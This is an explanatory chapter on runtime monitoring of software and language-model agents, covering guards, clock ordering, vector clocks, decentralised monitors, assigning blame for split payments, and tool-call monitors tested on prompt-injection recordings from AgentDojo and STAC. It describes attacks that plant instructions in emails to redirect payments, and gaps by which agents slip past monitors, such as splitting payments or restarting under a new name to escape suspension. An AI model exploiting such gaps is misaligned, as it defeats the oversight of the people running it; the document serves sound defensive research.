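A gate also has to be quick, because the agents wait for it. Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues built a platform, described in *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, that checks whether each attempted action is physically possible and whether it is permitted. The two checks run in parallel, and the action has to wait for the slower one. An impossible action fails. The platform also detects a forbidden action before it happens, but lets it go ahead and the agent loses points, because the designers chose sanctions over regimentation (making violations impossible).

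In the tests, agents moved packets around a 40-by-40 grid. The time for a check grew linearly with the number of past events because the platform keeps its full history. The store is indexed by agent and object, so the time depends on the length of each agent's own history. With 5,000 events spread evenly over 10 agents, looking up a fact about an agent means searching up to 500 entries, compared with up to 100 for 50 agents. A gate built this way would get slower every day unless the company deleted old records or kept only their effects, as RTEC does.

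### Which norms a guard can enforce

Even an infinitely fast gate cannot enforce every norm. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) define a guard as a function that takes the history so far and returns the states the system may enter next. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if it allows exactly the runs that comply. It must also avoid deadlock by always leaving at least one next state open.

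No guard can perfectly enforce the norm "file the receipt eventually". At each step, the agent can either wait or file. An agent that files after a million steps has complied, so a perfect guard must always allow one more step of waiting. But such a guard also allows the agent to wait forever, which violates the norm. A guard can enforce the norm imperfectly by, for example, making the agent file after 120 steps. The company has then in effect introduced a deadline, which rules out runs that would have complied by filing later.

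A guard can enforce safety norms perfectly if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose a1 may sign a contract that obliges it to pay p9 600 within an hour, and the only manager who can approve the payment is away all day. A guard with a short lookahead would let a1 sign, but by the end of the hour N1 and the contract would conflict, and the guard would have no permitted step to offer. A guard with a longer lookahead would have refused the signature. In a small example by Alechina and colleagues, a guard that looks two steps ahead lets the system deadlock, and looking three steps ahead prevents this.

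For a norm that forbids certain states, the guard never has to look ahead more steps than there are states in the system. A path of that length must visit some state twice, and if it has avoided the forbidden states until then, the system can repeat the loop forever without violating the norm. Alechina and colleagues also give a quicker method for such norms. Before the system starts, a program takes polynomial time to list every state from which a violation is inevitable. At run time, the guard only checks whether the next state is on the list. For norms and guards in general, checking whether a guard enforces a norm is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

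All these results assume that the guard has a finite model of everything the agents can do and observes the past perfectly. A company might have such a model for its payment system, but is unlikely to have one for an agent that can write and run its own programs. The model also lets a guard force an agent to act by blocking every other option. In practice, the agent can still let the deadline pass without acting.

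### Undoing an act and foreseeing one

If a bank lets the company recall a transfer within a day, a verdict after 16 seconds or even 105 minutes is early enough to recall the money. The verdict then has to arrive before the recall period ends, not before the payment completes. But undoing an act can be expensive and may not restore everything. A supplier that has already spent the money may be unable to return it, and someone who has read an email will still know what it said.

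A monitor can foresee some violations without statistics. For example, it can foresee a missed deadline while a receipt is still due, and the reminder after 90 minutes relies on this. The list of states from which a violation is inevitable also provides this kind of forecast, so the company can act before the agent reaches one of them.

For violations that are likely but not certain, complex event forecasting estimates the probability that a partial match will be completed within a given time. Suppose a1 has just made an unapproved payment of 300, and past logs show a 5% chance, in each ten-minute period after such a payment, of a second payment that completes a split payment. The probability over the full hour is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If no such second payment has occurred after 30 minutes, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

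Under the thresholds from the previous section, such a forecast justifies asking about an approval but not suspending the agents. It could never justify a penalty, because at that point the agent has complied with every norm. Forecasts are also less stable than verdicts because they depend on how agents behaved in the past. An update to the model behind a1 can suddenly make the forecasts wrong, and the reminders also change what agents do.

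### Knight Capital

A failure at the US stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows how much damage a slow response can do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold for each order, without testing whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was filled. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending smaller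 orders for customer orders that Knight had already filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 per second. The trades were reversible in the sense that Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back those it had sold, but it still lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", so lack of information was not the main problem. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up on the firm's main risk monitor. But the monitor sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits that applied. Its figures also lagged and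 became inaccurate when trading was heavy, which was when people needed them most.

The firm had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. People noticed the unusual positions almost at once, so nearly all of the 45 minutes counts as response time in the delay budget.

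An automatic response could have been much faster. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the program that sent the orders. Knight ended with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million within about a second. A simple event pattern would also have worked, one that detects when the program sends another order to fill an order that is already completely filled. One part of Knight's systems had the information about which orders were filled, but the program that sent the orders never received it. The SEC gives comparing outgoing with incoming orders as an example of a control that Knight lacked.

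A US rule already required brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. The SEC (2013) called its case against Knight its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

An automatic stop can also lose business, because a false alarm leaves customers waiting. Suppose a needless five-minute halt would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business. Five more minutes of the failure cost about $51 million. By the rule for alarm thresholds, the program should have stopped as soon as the probability of a fault exceeded 1/52, or about 2%.

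## Monitoring many agents and sources at once

Suppose a1 and a2 have separate monitors, and this time nobody approves p9. Each monitor receives one payment of 300, which N1 permits by itself, so both correctly report no violation on the records they have, even though the joined stream contains one.

The gap widens with the number of agents. If each monitor counts only its own agent's payments, an agent can pay p9 up to 499 an hour without approval, and 50 agents together can pay it 24,950. To close the gap, the company has to join the streams, which requires a common event format, a way to match identities across systems, and an order for the events.

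### A common format

Suppose a1 pays through the bank's programming interface (API), while a2 operates the bank's website by typing and clicking. The raw record of the first payment is a function call, and that of the second is a series of clicks and keystrokes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, describe a gateway that converts both into one kind of record, called an AgentEvent, before it lets an action through. The two payments could look like this:

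| Field | a1's payment | a2's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Task 17 | Task 22 |
| Agent | a1 | a2 |
| Channel | API | Website |
| Action type | API call | Click |
| Target | Payment service | Payment page |
| Payload | 30000 cents to account 4471 | 300.00 to "Northwind Ltd" |
| Provenance | Invoice from an email | Invoice shown on screen |
| Other context | Limits on what a1 may do | Text of the page |
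| Time | 100 | 130 |

Each new channel needs its own converter, but the company has to write each rule only once.

The gateway also keeps a history that no single agent has. In Chen and colleagues' main example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, but together they send payroll information out of the company. To detect this, the gateway stores sensitive values when a tool returns them and searches later payloads for the same values. These checks do not use an agent's statement about where a value came from as evidence.

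The researchers tested the gateway on 300 cases of their own, 172 of which it should block. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases. Llama Guard is a text classifier, VeriSafe checks single actions against logical rules, and AgentSpec is a rule language for agents.

| System | Information used | Forbidden actions blocked (of 172) | Permitted actions blocked (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
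| VeriSafe | Current action | 65 | 27 |
| Llama Guard | Current action | 134 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | Current action and earlier text | 92 | 0 |
| AgentSpec | Current and earlier actions | 162 | 11 |
| OpenAgentFlow | Current and earlier actions, with sources of values | 164 | 10 |

AgentSpec did almost as well as the new system once it had the shared history, so most of the benefit probably comes from having that history in a structured form. Llama Guard did worse when it was given only more text.

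A second test used AgentDojo-Traj, a public set of 1,220 proposed actions, each with the user's request and the history before it. The gateway stopped 340 of 352 unsafe actions and interfered with 17 of 868 safe ones. It sent 502 actions to a language model for a final decision. When the same model judged all 1,220 actions alone, it stopped 347 unsafe actions but also interfered with 99 safe ones. In 98 runs on an Android emulator, the gateway blocked only 82.5% of attacks. In total, 99% of the rule checks take less than half a millisecond.

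These tests provide little evidence about large groups of agents. The experiment on passing data between agents and applications had only three chains, with 14 steps in total. The gateway blocked the unsafe reuse of data and allowed the safe chain.

OpenAgentFlow, as Chen and colleagues describe it, might also miss the split payment. It keeps a separate history for each session, and a1 and a2 are working on different tasks. Its rules match features such as the source of a value, the target and the type of action, but Chen and colleagues don't list totals among them. To catch the payment, the company would have to put all payments in one session and add a running total for each payee.

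### Matching identities

One record in the payments table contains an account number and the other contains a company name. A monitor can add the payments together only if a register links both the account number and the company name to p9.

Mistakes in the register can cause both missed violations and false alarms. If the register omits p9's second bank account, agents can pay 300 into each account unnoticed. If it lists two suppliers with the same name as one, the monitor raises false alarms. Joining the logs can also count one payment twice. When the agent's log and the bank's log both contain the payment of 300 at minute 100, the joined stream appears to show 600, so the records need a common payment number.

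Different norms depend on different identities. N1 depends on the payee but not on which agent paid. N2 and any suspension also depend on the agent, so an agent that restarts under a new name could escape its suspension. In their audit of intrusion detectors, Heinzl and Nissl found only one paper that addresses identifiers being reused for something else. None of the audited papers explains how to link an account that appears on two machines.

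### When time stamps fix an order

Suppose the finance office's clock stamps an approval for p9 at 12:00:00, and the bank's clock stamps a payment of 600 at 12:00:03. Each clock may be off by 2 seconds, so the approval could have come at 12:00:02 and the payment at 12:00:01. The monitor therefore cannot determine whether the approval came before the payment.

With clock error as the only information, one event certainly came before another only if:

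```
later stamp - earlier stamp  >  error bound of clock 1 + error bound of clock 2
```

Here the stamps would have to be more than 4 seconds apart. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) uses a single limit on the difference between any two clocks, which in this example would also be 4 seconds. Events with stamps closer together than that may have happened in either order or at the same time.

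Time limits become uncertain in the same way. Under N1's 60-minute limit, two small payments certainly count together if their timestamps are at most 59 minutes and 56 seconds apart, and certainly do not if they are more than 60 minutes and 4 seconds apart. In between, the verdict should be "undecided". As with unseen actions, a verdict must hold for every run that fits the records. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) applies the same rule to uncertain delays.

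Clock errors can be much larger than 2 seconds. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study in which only 74% of about 8,000 web servers had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Synchronisation has probably improved since then, but a company should measure its own clock errors before relying on an error bound.

A clock error of a few seconds rarely matters for agents that act a few times an hour. But if two machines each make 100 payments a second and their clocks may differ by 4 seconds in either direction, the monitor cannot order a payment on one machine relative to about 800 payments on the other. Events from a single machine are easier to order because a constant error shifts all their timestamps equally. Their order is correct as long as the clock never runs backwards and there is a rule for ordering events with equal timestamps.

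### The five parts of a time model

Somebody has to specify what a time stamp means and what a monitor may conclude from it. Heinzl and Nissl call this specification a time model and divide it into five parts. The last column shows what the bill-paying company might choose.

| Part | What it specifies | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time domain | The units, and how to treat equal stamps | Whole seconds; equal stamps leave the order open |
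| Sources | What each source's stamps mean and how accurate they are | The bank stamps the time of payment, within 2 seconds |
| Delivery | How late a record can arrive | At most 90 minutes |
| Basis of order | Whether order comes from stamps or from recorded messages | Stamps within a source; messages or a gap of over 4 seconds between sources |
| Verdict policy | When a verdict becomes final | When no relevant record can still arrive |

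Heinzl and Nissl checked the full texts of 160 papers for such assumptions. None quantifies the clock error that remains after synchronisation, although ordering events from different machines by time stamps alone depends on that error. Some older systems for combining alerts, almost all from 2000 to 2006, at least required synchronised clocks or allowed for drift.

The audited papers on recent detectors also leave open which conclusions would still hold if records were late or missing. Of the 52 papers whose systems work on event records from computers, or on conclusions drawn from them, only four describe the order in which records arrive or must arrive. Heinzl and Nissl suggest these gaps may exist because researchers test detectors on stored datasets, where questions of delivery do not come up. Their audit did not cover norm monitors, but a company that builds one from ordinary logs faces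 the same questions.

### Order from messages

Messages between machines can establish an order without accurate clocks, because nobody can receive a message before somebody has sent it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport used this fact to define "happened before". *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) gives his three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
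2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events that these rules do not connect are unordered.

A vector clock lets a program check this relation by comparing numbers. Each participant keeps a list of counters, one for each participant. In the scheme described in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a participant adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events and attaches its list to every message it sends. The receiver adds 1 to its own counter and raises each of its other counters to the value in the message if that value is higher.

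Suppose the finance office approves p9 this time and sends the approval to a1. The counters stand for the finance office, a1 and a2, in that order.

| Event | Vector |
|---|---|
| The finance office sends a1 an approval of 600 for p9 | (1, 0, 0) |
| a1 receives the approval | (1, 1, 0) |
| a1 pays p9 300 | (1, 2, 0) |
| a2 pays p9 300 | (0, 0, 1) |
| a1 sends a2 a message about its payment | (1, 3, 0) |
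| a2 receives the message | (1, 3, 2) |

One event happened before another if and only if their vectors differ and no number in the first event's vector is higher than the corresponding number in the second's. The approval, (1, 0, 0), therefore happened before a1's payment, (1, 2, 0), even if the clocks are an hour apart. The approval and a2's payment, (0, 0, 1), are unordered.

The monitor can still reach a verdict if N1 dates a combined payment to its last part. That part is either a1's payment or a later one by a2, and both come after the approval. If N1 dated it to the first part, the verdict would be "undecided", because a2 may have paid before the approval. The approval numbers suggested earlier would also settle the order if agents could not guess them, because an agent could then quote a number only after the finance office had issued it.

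The vector of a2's payment has zeros for the finance office and a1. So no recorded message, direct or relayed, could have told a2 about the approval or a1's payment before it paid. This matters when the company decides who is to blame. But vector clocks cover only communication that the system tracks, so a phone call would leave the zeros unchanged. Also, "happened before" means only that one event could have influenced another, not that it did.

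### How many orders a monitor must consider

Suppose two sources each record 10 events, and no messages or time stamps show how one source's events are ordered relative to the other's. The order within each source is fixed, but the two lists can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways. A monitor that checked each combined order separately would be slow even for this short stream.

Many norms depend only on whether a certain state could have occurred, such as both agents holding the same approval at once. A monitor can check these norms by examining only the consistent cuts. *Space Efficient Breadth-First and Level Traversals of Consistent Global States* (2017) defines a consistent cut as a set of events that includes, for each event in it, everything that happened before that event. Each cut represents a state the whole system may have been in. With no messages, the number of events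 each source has completed, from 0 to 10, determines the cut, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 cuts. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025) points out that an observer without real time cannot tell which sequence of these states occurred.

Messages between sources rule out some states. If the first source sends a message as its eighth event and the second source receives it as its fifth, the second source cannot have completed five events before the first has completed eight. This excludes 6 × 8 = 48 states and leaves 73.

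The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of sources. If each source has 10 events and the sources exchange no messages, five sources have 11⁵ = 161,051 possible states, and ten have about 26 billion. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a monitor that ignores some details of how events can interleave. It is faster but less precise than an exact monitor, so the paper combines the two. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) argues that any monitor for systems with imperfectly synchronised clocks involves a choice among accuracy, concurrency and efficiency.

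The norm's author can avoid much of this work. The payments to p9 total 600 in either order, so a monitor for N1 can add them up without ordering them. It needs the order of events only to check the approval, and the time stamps to check that the payments fall within an hour.

### What an agent had been told when it acted

A monitor with the complete log can check whether an agent's decision was correct given everything that had happened. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a logic for checking whether the decision was correct given only what had reached the agent.

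In Bollig's example, one agent tests a software change, another checks its security, and a third decides whether to merge it into the main program. The third agent may merge only if the latest test result it has received is a pass, the latest security result it has received is a clearance, and both concern the version it is about to merge. Suppose the tester reports a pass, a further test then fails, and the report of the failure is still on its way when the third agent decides. The condition holds, so the agent merges. A monitor that sorted all messages by sending time would place the failure before the decision and block the merge, although the rule allows it.

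The formulas can use "since", as in "no failure since a pass", and can refer to another agent's latest event about which information has arrived. Each message carries the information used to evaluate them: a vector clock, the truth values of the relevant formulas at the latest known event of each agent, and selected data. The receiver copies the values for an agent if the message contains newer information about that agent than the receiver already has. Bollig proves that every value computed this way agrees with the definition of the logic, and a proof checker has verified the central theorem.

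For the merge condition, the monitor takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. At this rate, 1,000 agents would add about half a megabyte to every message. Including only the agents that the formulas mention would reduce the added data.

Such a condition would not prevent the split payment. Suppose a2 may pay p9 only if its own payment and the payments it has heard of total less than 500. If a1 has sent no message about its payment, a2 counts only its own 300 and pays. Likewise, a1 pays if it has not heard from a2. Both agents satisfy the condition, but together they violate N1. A monitor of the joined stream would detect the violation afterwards. To prevent it, the company would need a gate like the one in the last section, which checks payments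 to the same payee one at a time.

### One monitor or several

Sending all records to a central monitor is simple, but the network may not have the capacity, and separate companies may refuse to hand over their logs. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, give the example of a car, where sensor readings share a network with safety-critical systems. They place a monitor at each component, and the monitors exchange formulas instead of events.

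Their method uses progression, which rewrites a formula after every step into what remains to be checked. For example, "always F" becomes "F at this step, and always F from the next step". If a monitor cannot observe part of a formula, it turns that part into a condition on the past and sends the formula to a monitor that can check that part.

Suppose the company forbids a1 and a2 to pay p9 in the same minute without an approval. There are three monitors, one at the finance office and one at each agent. Both agents pay p9 in minute 1, and no approval is in force. In the main line of reasoning, which follows an example by Bauer and Falcone, the monitors do the following:

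| Minute | Monitor | What it checks | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance office | No approval is in force | To a1's monitor: "a1 and a2 both paid one minute ago" |
| 2 | a1 | a1 paid in minute 1 | To a2's monitor: "a2 paid two minutes ago" |
| 3 | a2 | a2 paid in minute 1 | Nothing, as the violation is now established |

A central monitor with instant access to all the records would have detected the violation in minute 1. The delay arises because the monitors pass the formula from one to the next, and each message takes one step. Bauer and Falcone prove that with n monitors the verdict comes at most n steps late, so each monitor has to remember only its last n events. A delay of at most three steps is harmless, but with 1,000 monitors and one-minute steps the delay could reach almost 17 hours.

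In simulations with three components, the decentralised monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as the central design on random formulas. On formulas that follow common specification patterns, they sent between 4% and 22% as many, and their verdicts came less than one step later on average.

These savings are probably an upper estimate. In the central design, every component sent a message at every step, even if nothing relevant had happened. A company whose agents pay a few bills an hour would send a record only for each payment, approval or receipt. The comparison also counts messages regardless of length, and a formula can be longer than the record of a payment.

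The method also assumes that all components work in step and that each message arrives exactly one step later. A follow-up, *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014), notes this reliance on perfect synchrony. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) replaces the shared clock with a local clock for each monitor that drifts slightly.

*Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (2023) covers monitoring over networks with varying delays. In one experiment, two monitors ran the same fire-risk calculation on sensor data, and an alarm went off if either found a risk. When part of the network slowed down, a positive result came by the faster route, but a negative result had to wait for answers from both monitors. Confirming that nobody approved a payment is similarly slow because it requires an answer from every source.

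The bill-paying company can monitor many agents without such exchanges by dividing the work by payee. Ten monitors could each receive all payments and approvals for a tenth of the payees. Checking N1 never requires adding up payments to different payees, so these monitors don't need to communicate. A norm limiting the company's total spending would require another monitor to add up their totals.

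### Who is responsible for the sum

In the earlier case where nobody approves p9, the formal version of N1 produces violation(n1,p9), which identifies the payee but no agent. This is enough to stop further payments, but not to impose a sanction, because a sanction must be directed at a specific agent.

The company could blame the agent that acted last, since a2's payment brought the total to 600. This rule is simple, but it penalises a2 for an act that would have been permitted if a1 had not paid first. In the payroll example, it would blame only the sales agent, which may have been unable to tell that the report contained payroll data. The rule also fails if the company cannot determine from the clocks which agent acted last.

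Another test is whether the violation would have happened without a given agent's act. With two payments of 300, each one is necessary, so both agents are responsible. But if a third agent also pays 300, removing any one payment still leaves a total of 600, which is a violation, so by this test none of the three agents is responsible.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this problem. Each agent's share of the responsibility is the fraction of all possible orders of payment in which its payment makes the total reach the limit. With three payments of 300, each agent bears a third of the responsibility. If the payments are instead 400, 150 and 100, the payment of 400 reaches the limit in four of the six possible orders and each of the others does so in one, so the first agent bears two thirds of the responsibility and the others a sixth each.

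None of these tests accounts for what the agents could have known. Vector clocks provide some evidence of this. The table assumes a1 paid first.

| Recorded messages before a2's payment | What follows |
|---|---|
| a2 had received word of a1's payment | a2 could have avoided the violation |
| a1 had sent word, but it had not arrived | Neither agent could have avoided it with the information it had |
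| a1 had sent nothing | a1 is at fault if it had a duty to report its payments; otherwise the fault lies with whoever set up the work |

A message before the second payment may also be evidence of collusion, although agents that share a supplier have innocent reasons to write to each other. The company can use this evidence only if it keeps the messages along with the payments. OpenAgentFlow's audit records would help with the payroll case because they link each decision to its evidence, and the gateway's history shows which earlier event a sensitive value came from.

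The company could also address the norm to the group and sanction all its members. Each agent then has a reason to watch the others, but a1 would be punished for a payment by a2 that it could not foresee or prevent. Collective punishment is easier to justify if the members can see and block each other's payments.

A better solution is to give each agent a duty that it can fulfil alone. For example, a norm could require every agent to reserve a payment in a shared account before making it. The account would accept one reservation at a time and refuse any that would bring an unapproved total to 500. An agent that pays without a reservation violates this norm whatever the others do. If both agents have valid reservations and the total is still too high, whoever runs the account is at fault.

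## Checking language-model agents by their tool calls

Until now, a1 and a2 could have been any kind of program. Suppose instead that each is an agent built on a language model. A user writes a request, and the model responds with a message or a tool call. A program outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. The payment to p7 could then produce these records:

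| Step | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | "Pay the June invoice from p7" |
| 2 | Tool call | read_invoice(p7, June) |
| 3 | Tool result | 900, account 2290 |
| 4 | Tool call | request_approval(p7, 900) |
| 5 | Tool result | Approved by the manager |
| 6 | Tool call | send_money(p7, 900) |
| 7 | Tool result | Paid |
| 8 | Message to the user | "I have paid the invoice" |

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. A monitor between the model and its tools can therefore observe what the agent does without access to the model. In their system, ContrAgent, each agent action is one event, and the monitor adds the tool's result to that event when it arrives. Such a monitor can check the payee and the amount in step 6 before any money leaves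 the account. It can check the result only after the tool has run, and by then hiding a bad result from the agent does not undo the payment.

### What a converted call leaves out

A general rule about payments has to cover send_money, schedule_transaction and any other payment tool, so a converter first gives each call a type. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this by searching the tool's name for keywords such as "delete", "transfer" and "approve". (This is a separate study from the one on medical evacuation flights, although Kekatos is the first author of both.)

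In one of their examples, an agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The converter drops the first two calls and all the arguments, which leaves an approval followed by a destructive action. The run therefore complies with the rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval, but it would also comply if the agent had confirmed the deletion of one file and then deleted another. A monitor for N1 could not use these events, because it needs the payee and the amount.

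Keywords can also match the wrong tools. The keyword "ack", meant for acknowledgements, matched the word "slack". The converter therefore counted 595 calls as approvals when they actually added people to a Slack workspace or removed them from it, and these false approvals suppressed every later alarm in the same runs. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules detected in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Such errors are hard to notice in use because they make the monitor raise fewer alarms.

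### Rules on one call and rules on history

Kekatos and colleagues divide rules for agents into four classes by what a monitor needs to know. The examples here are for the bill-paying company.

| What the rule depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| The pending call alone | Never pay more than 5,000 at once |
| Earlier events with matching data | Pay only payees that appear in the account history |
| Earlier events and the time since then | Get an approval for the payee in the 24 hours before a large payment |
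| The meaning of a text | Do not mislead a supplier |

AgentSpec and Progent, two rule languages for agents, have been described as working mainly on the pending call. Typical rules block payments above some amount, limit the agent to a list of tools, or ask the user before any deletion. But Kekatos and colleagues credit AgentSpec with some rules that take history into account, and Xiao and colleagues group Progent with systems that track data and privileges across a run. AgentSpec also did well in the gateway tests by Chen and colleagues once it had the shared history. With enough custom code, a rule engine can store whatever history a rule needs, whereas in a temporal logic the rule writer only states the condition on the past and the monitor keeps track of the history.

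Xiao and colleagues construct four violations in which every call also occurs in some compliant run:

- The agent issues a refund before checking the refund policy.
- The agent changes a file after the money-laundering check on it.
- The agent makes a third transfer when the limit is two.
- The agent reads untrusted content and then sends a message without asking for confirmation again.

A guard that looks at one call at a time misses all four, because no single call is wrong.

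### Temporal logic instead of event engines

Most of this work uses temporal logic, including the logic behind MonPoly, rather than event recognition engines such as RTEC or CORE. One likely reason is that a guard only has to allow or block the next call, so it doesn't need a list of all matches.

Much of event recognition still applies to tool calls. The rule "no refund before a policy check" is a pattern with a sequence and a negation. ContrAgent keeps counters and facts such as the caller's identity from one event to the next, which serve as fluents. The difference between "violated" and "undecided" determines which calls a guard can block and which duties it has to leave open.

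Late records are less of a problem when all of one agent's calls pass through a guard, because the guard receives them in order and before they take effect. An approval from another system can still arrive late. The tests below follow one agent at a time, so they provide little evidence about violations that are visible only when several event streams are joined.

### Replaying recorded attacks

AgentDojo is a set of test tasks for prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. It comes with recorded runs, with labels for whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. Kekatos and colleagues replayed the recordings of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without running an agent. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

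- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

They applied the same rules to two other collections. STAC contains 483 recorded chains in which ordinary-looking calls lead up to a harmful one, and for these they ran MonPoly itself on the exported events. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

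| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

Three other monitors, including the verified VeriMon, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This agreement is good evidence that the programs apply the formula correctly, but not that the formula is a good rule.

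The rules raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs, so they are unsuitable for blocking calls, and the researchers recommend them only for selecting runs for human review. Reviewers could still have a lot to read. If there were one successful attack per 1,000 runs, only about one alarm in 400 would be real. The results vary by type of task. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel booking, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

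The detection rate for AgentDojo may be too high. A run counts as detected if any rule fires at any point, even on a payment the user asked for. The rules also fired in 938 of the 4,749 runs where the attack failed (about 20%), so some of the detections in successful attacks are probably coincidences.

The choice of keywords also matters. The converter assigned the correct type to 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools. Across four different assignments of tools to types, the detection rate in AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false-alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. Across recordings from 22 models, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%.

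Most unsafe records in R-Judge are harmful because of their content, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. The detection rate there is low because any monitor that checks only the type and order of calls does not check that content.

### Why the rules became a list of risky actions

All five rules refer to approvals, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o contains an approval, so the condition "without an earlier approval" is always true. The rules therefore fire on every risky action and give the same verdicts as a list of forbidden keywords would.

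Better logging could not have fixed this, because the runs contain no user approvals to log. Each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start, and the user would need another turn to approve anything the agent then proposed. AgentDojo's 68 tools also include no approval tool.

STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, so users could give approval. On a strict reading, 39 of the 483 chains include a user message giving permission, but the permission comes before the harmful step in only three.

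For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that must ask the user before they change anything. The average run has 7.08 user messages, and in 1,039 runs (52.5%) the user gives permission before the agent makes a change. This suggests that approvals are scarce in the attack collections because of how researchers designed them, and that monitors could find approvals in real logs. But τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well the five rules would work when approvals are present.

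The AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge recordings also contain no time stamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule lets the agent export data only if it received consent in the last 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after consent as a violation. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces that the researchers generated for seven such rules. These results confirm that MonPoly measures time correctly, but they do not show that agents break such rules or that the rules stop attacks.

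### Checking where the payee came from

A more specific rule can use the history that AgentDojo does record. In two banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The calls have the same names and order, so a rule can tell the runs apart only by comparing the payment with the earlier records.

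Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the rule on moving money with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. They similarly changed the rule on sending data out to fire only on emails to people who aren't in the user's contacts.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
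| Transfer to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any email (office work) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (office work) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In the 25 harmless banking runs, the stricter condition reduced false alarms from 11 to 6. This is a small sample, but a larger comparison supports the improvement. The stricter condition removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs from many models. It can't add any, because it fires only where the general rule also fires.

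The rule still flags a quarter of harmless runs, which is a lot. It treats every first payment as suspicious, but companies pay new suppliers all the time. N1 handles this better because it accepts a new payee with an approval, but the recordings contain no approvals, so they can't be used to test such a rule. More generally, a monitor should not treat records that an outsider can write to as evidence.

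### How early the rules fired

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful call takes effect.

| When a rule first fired | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

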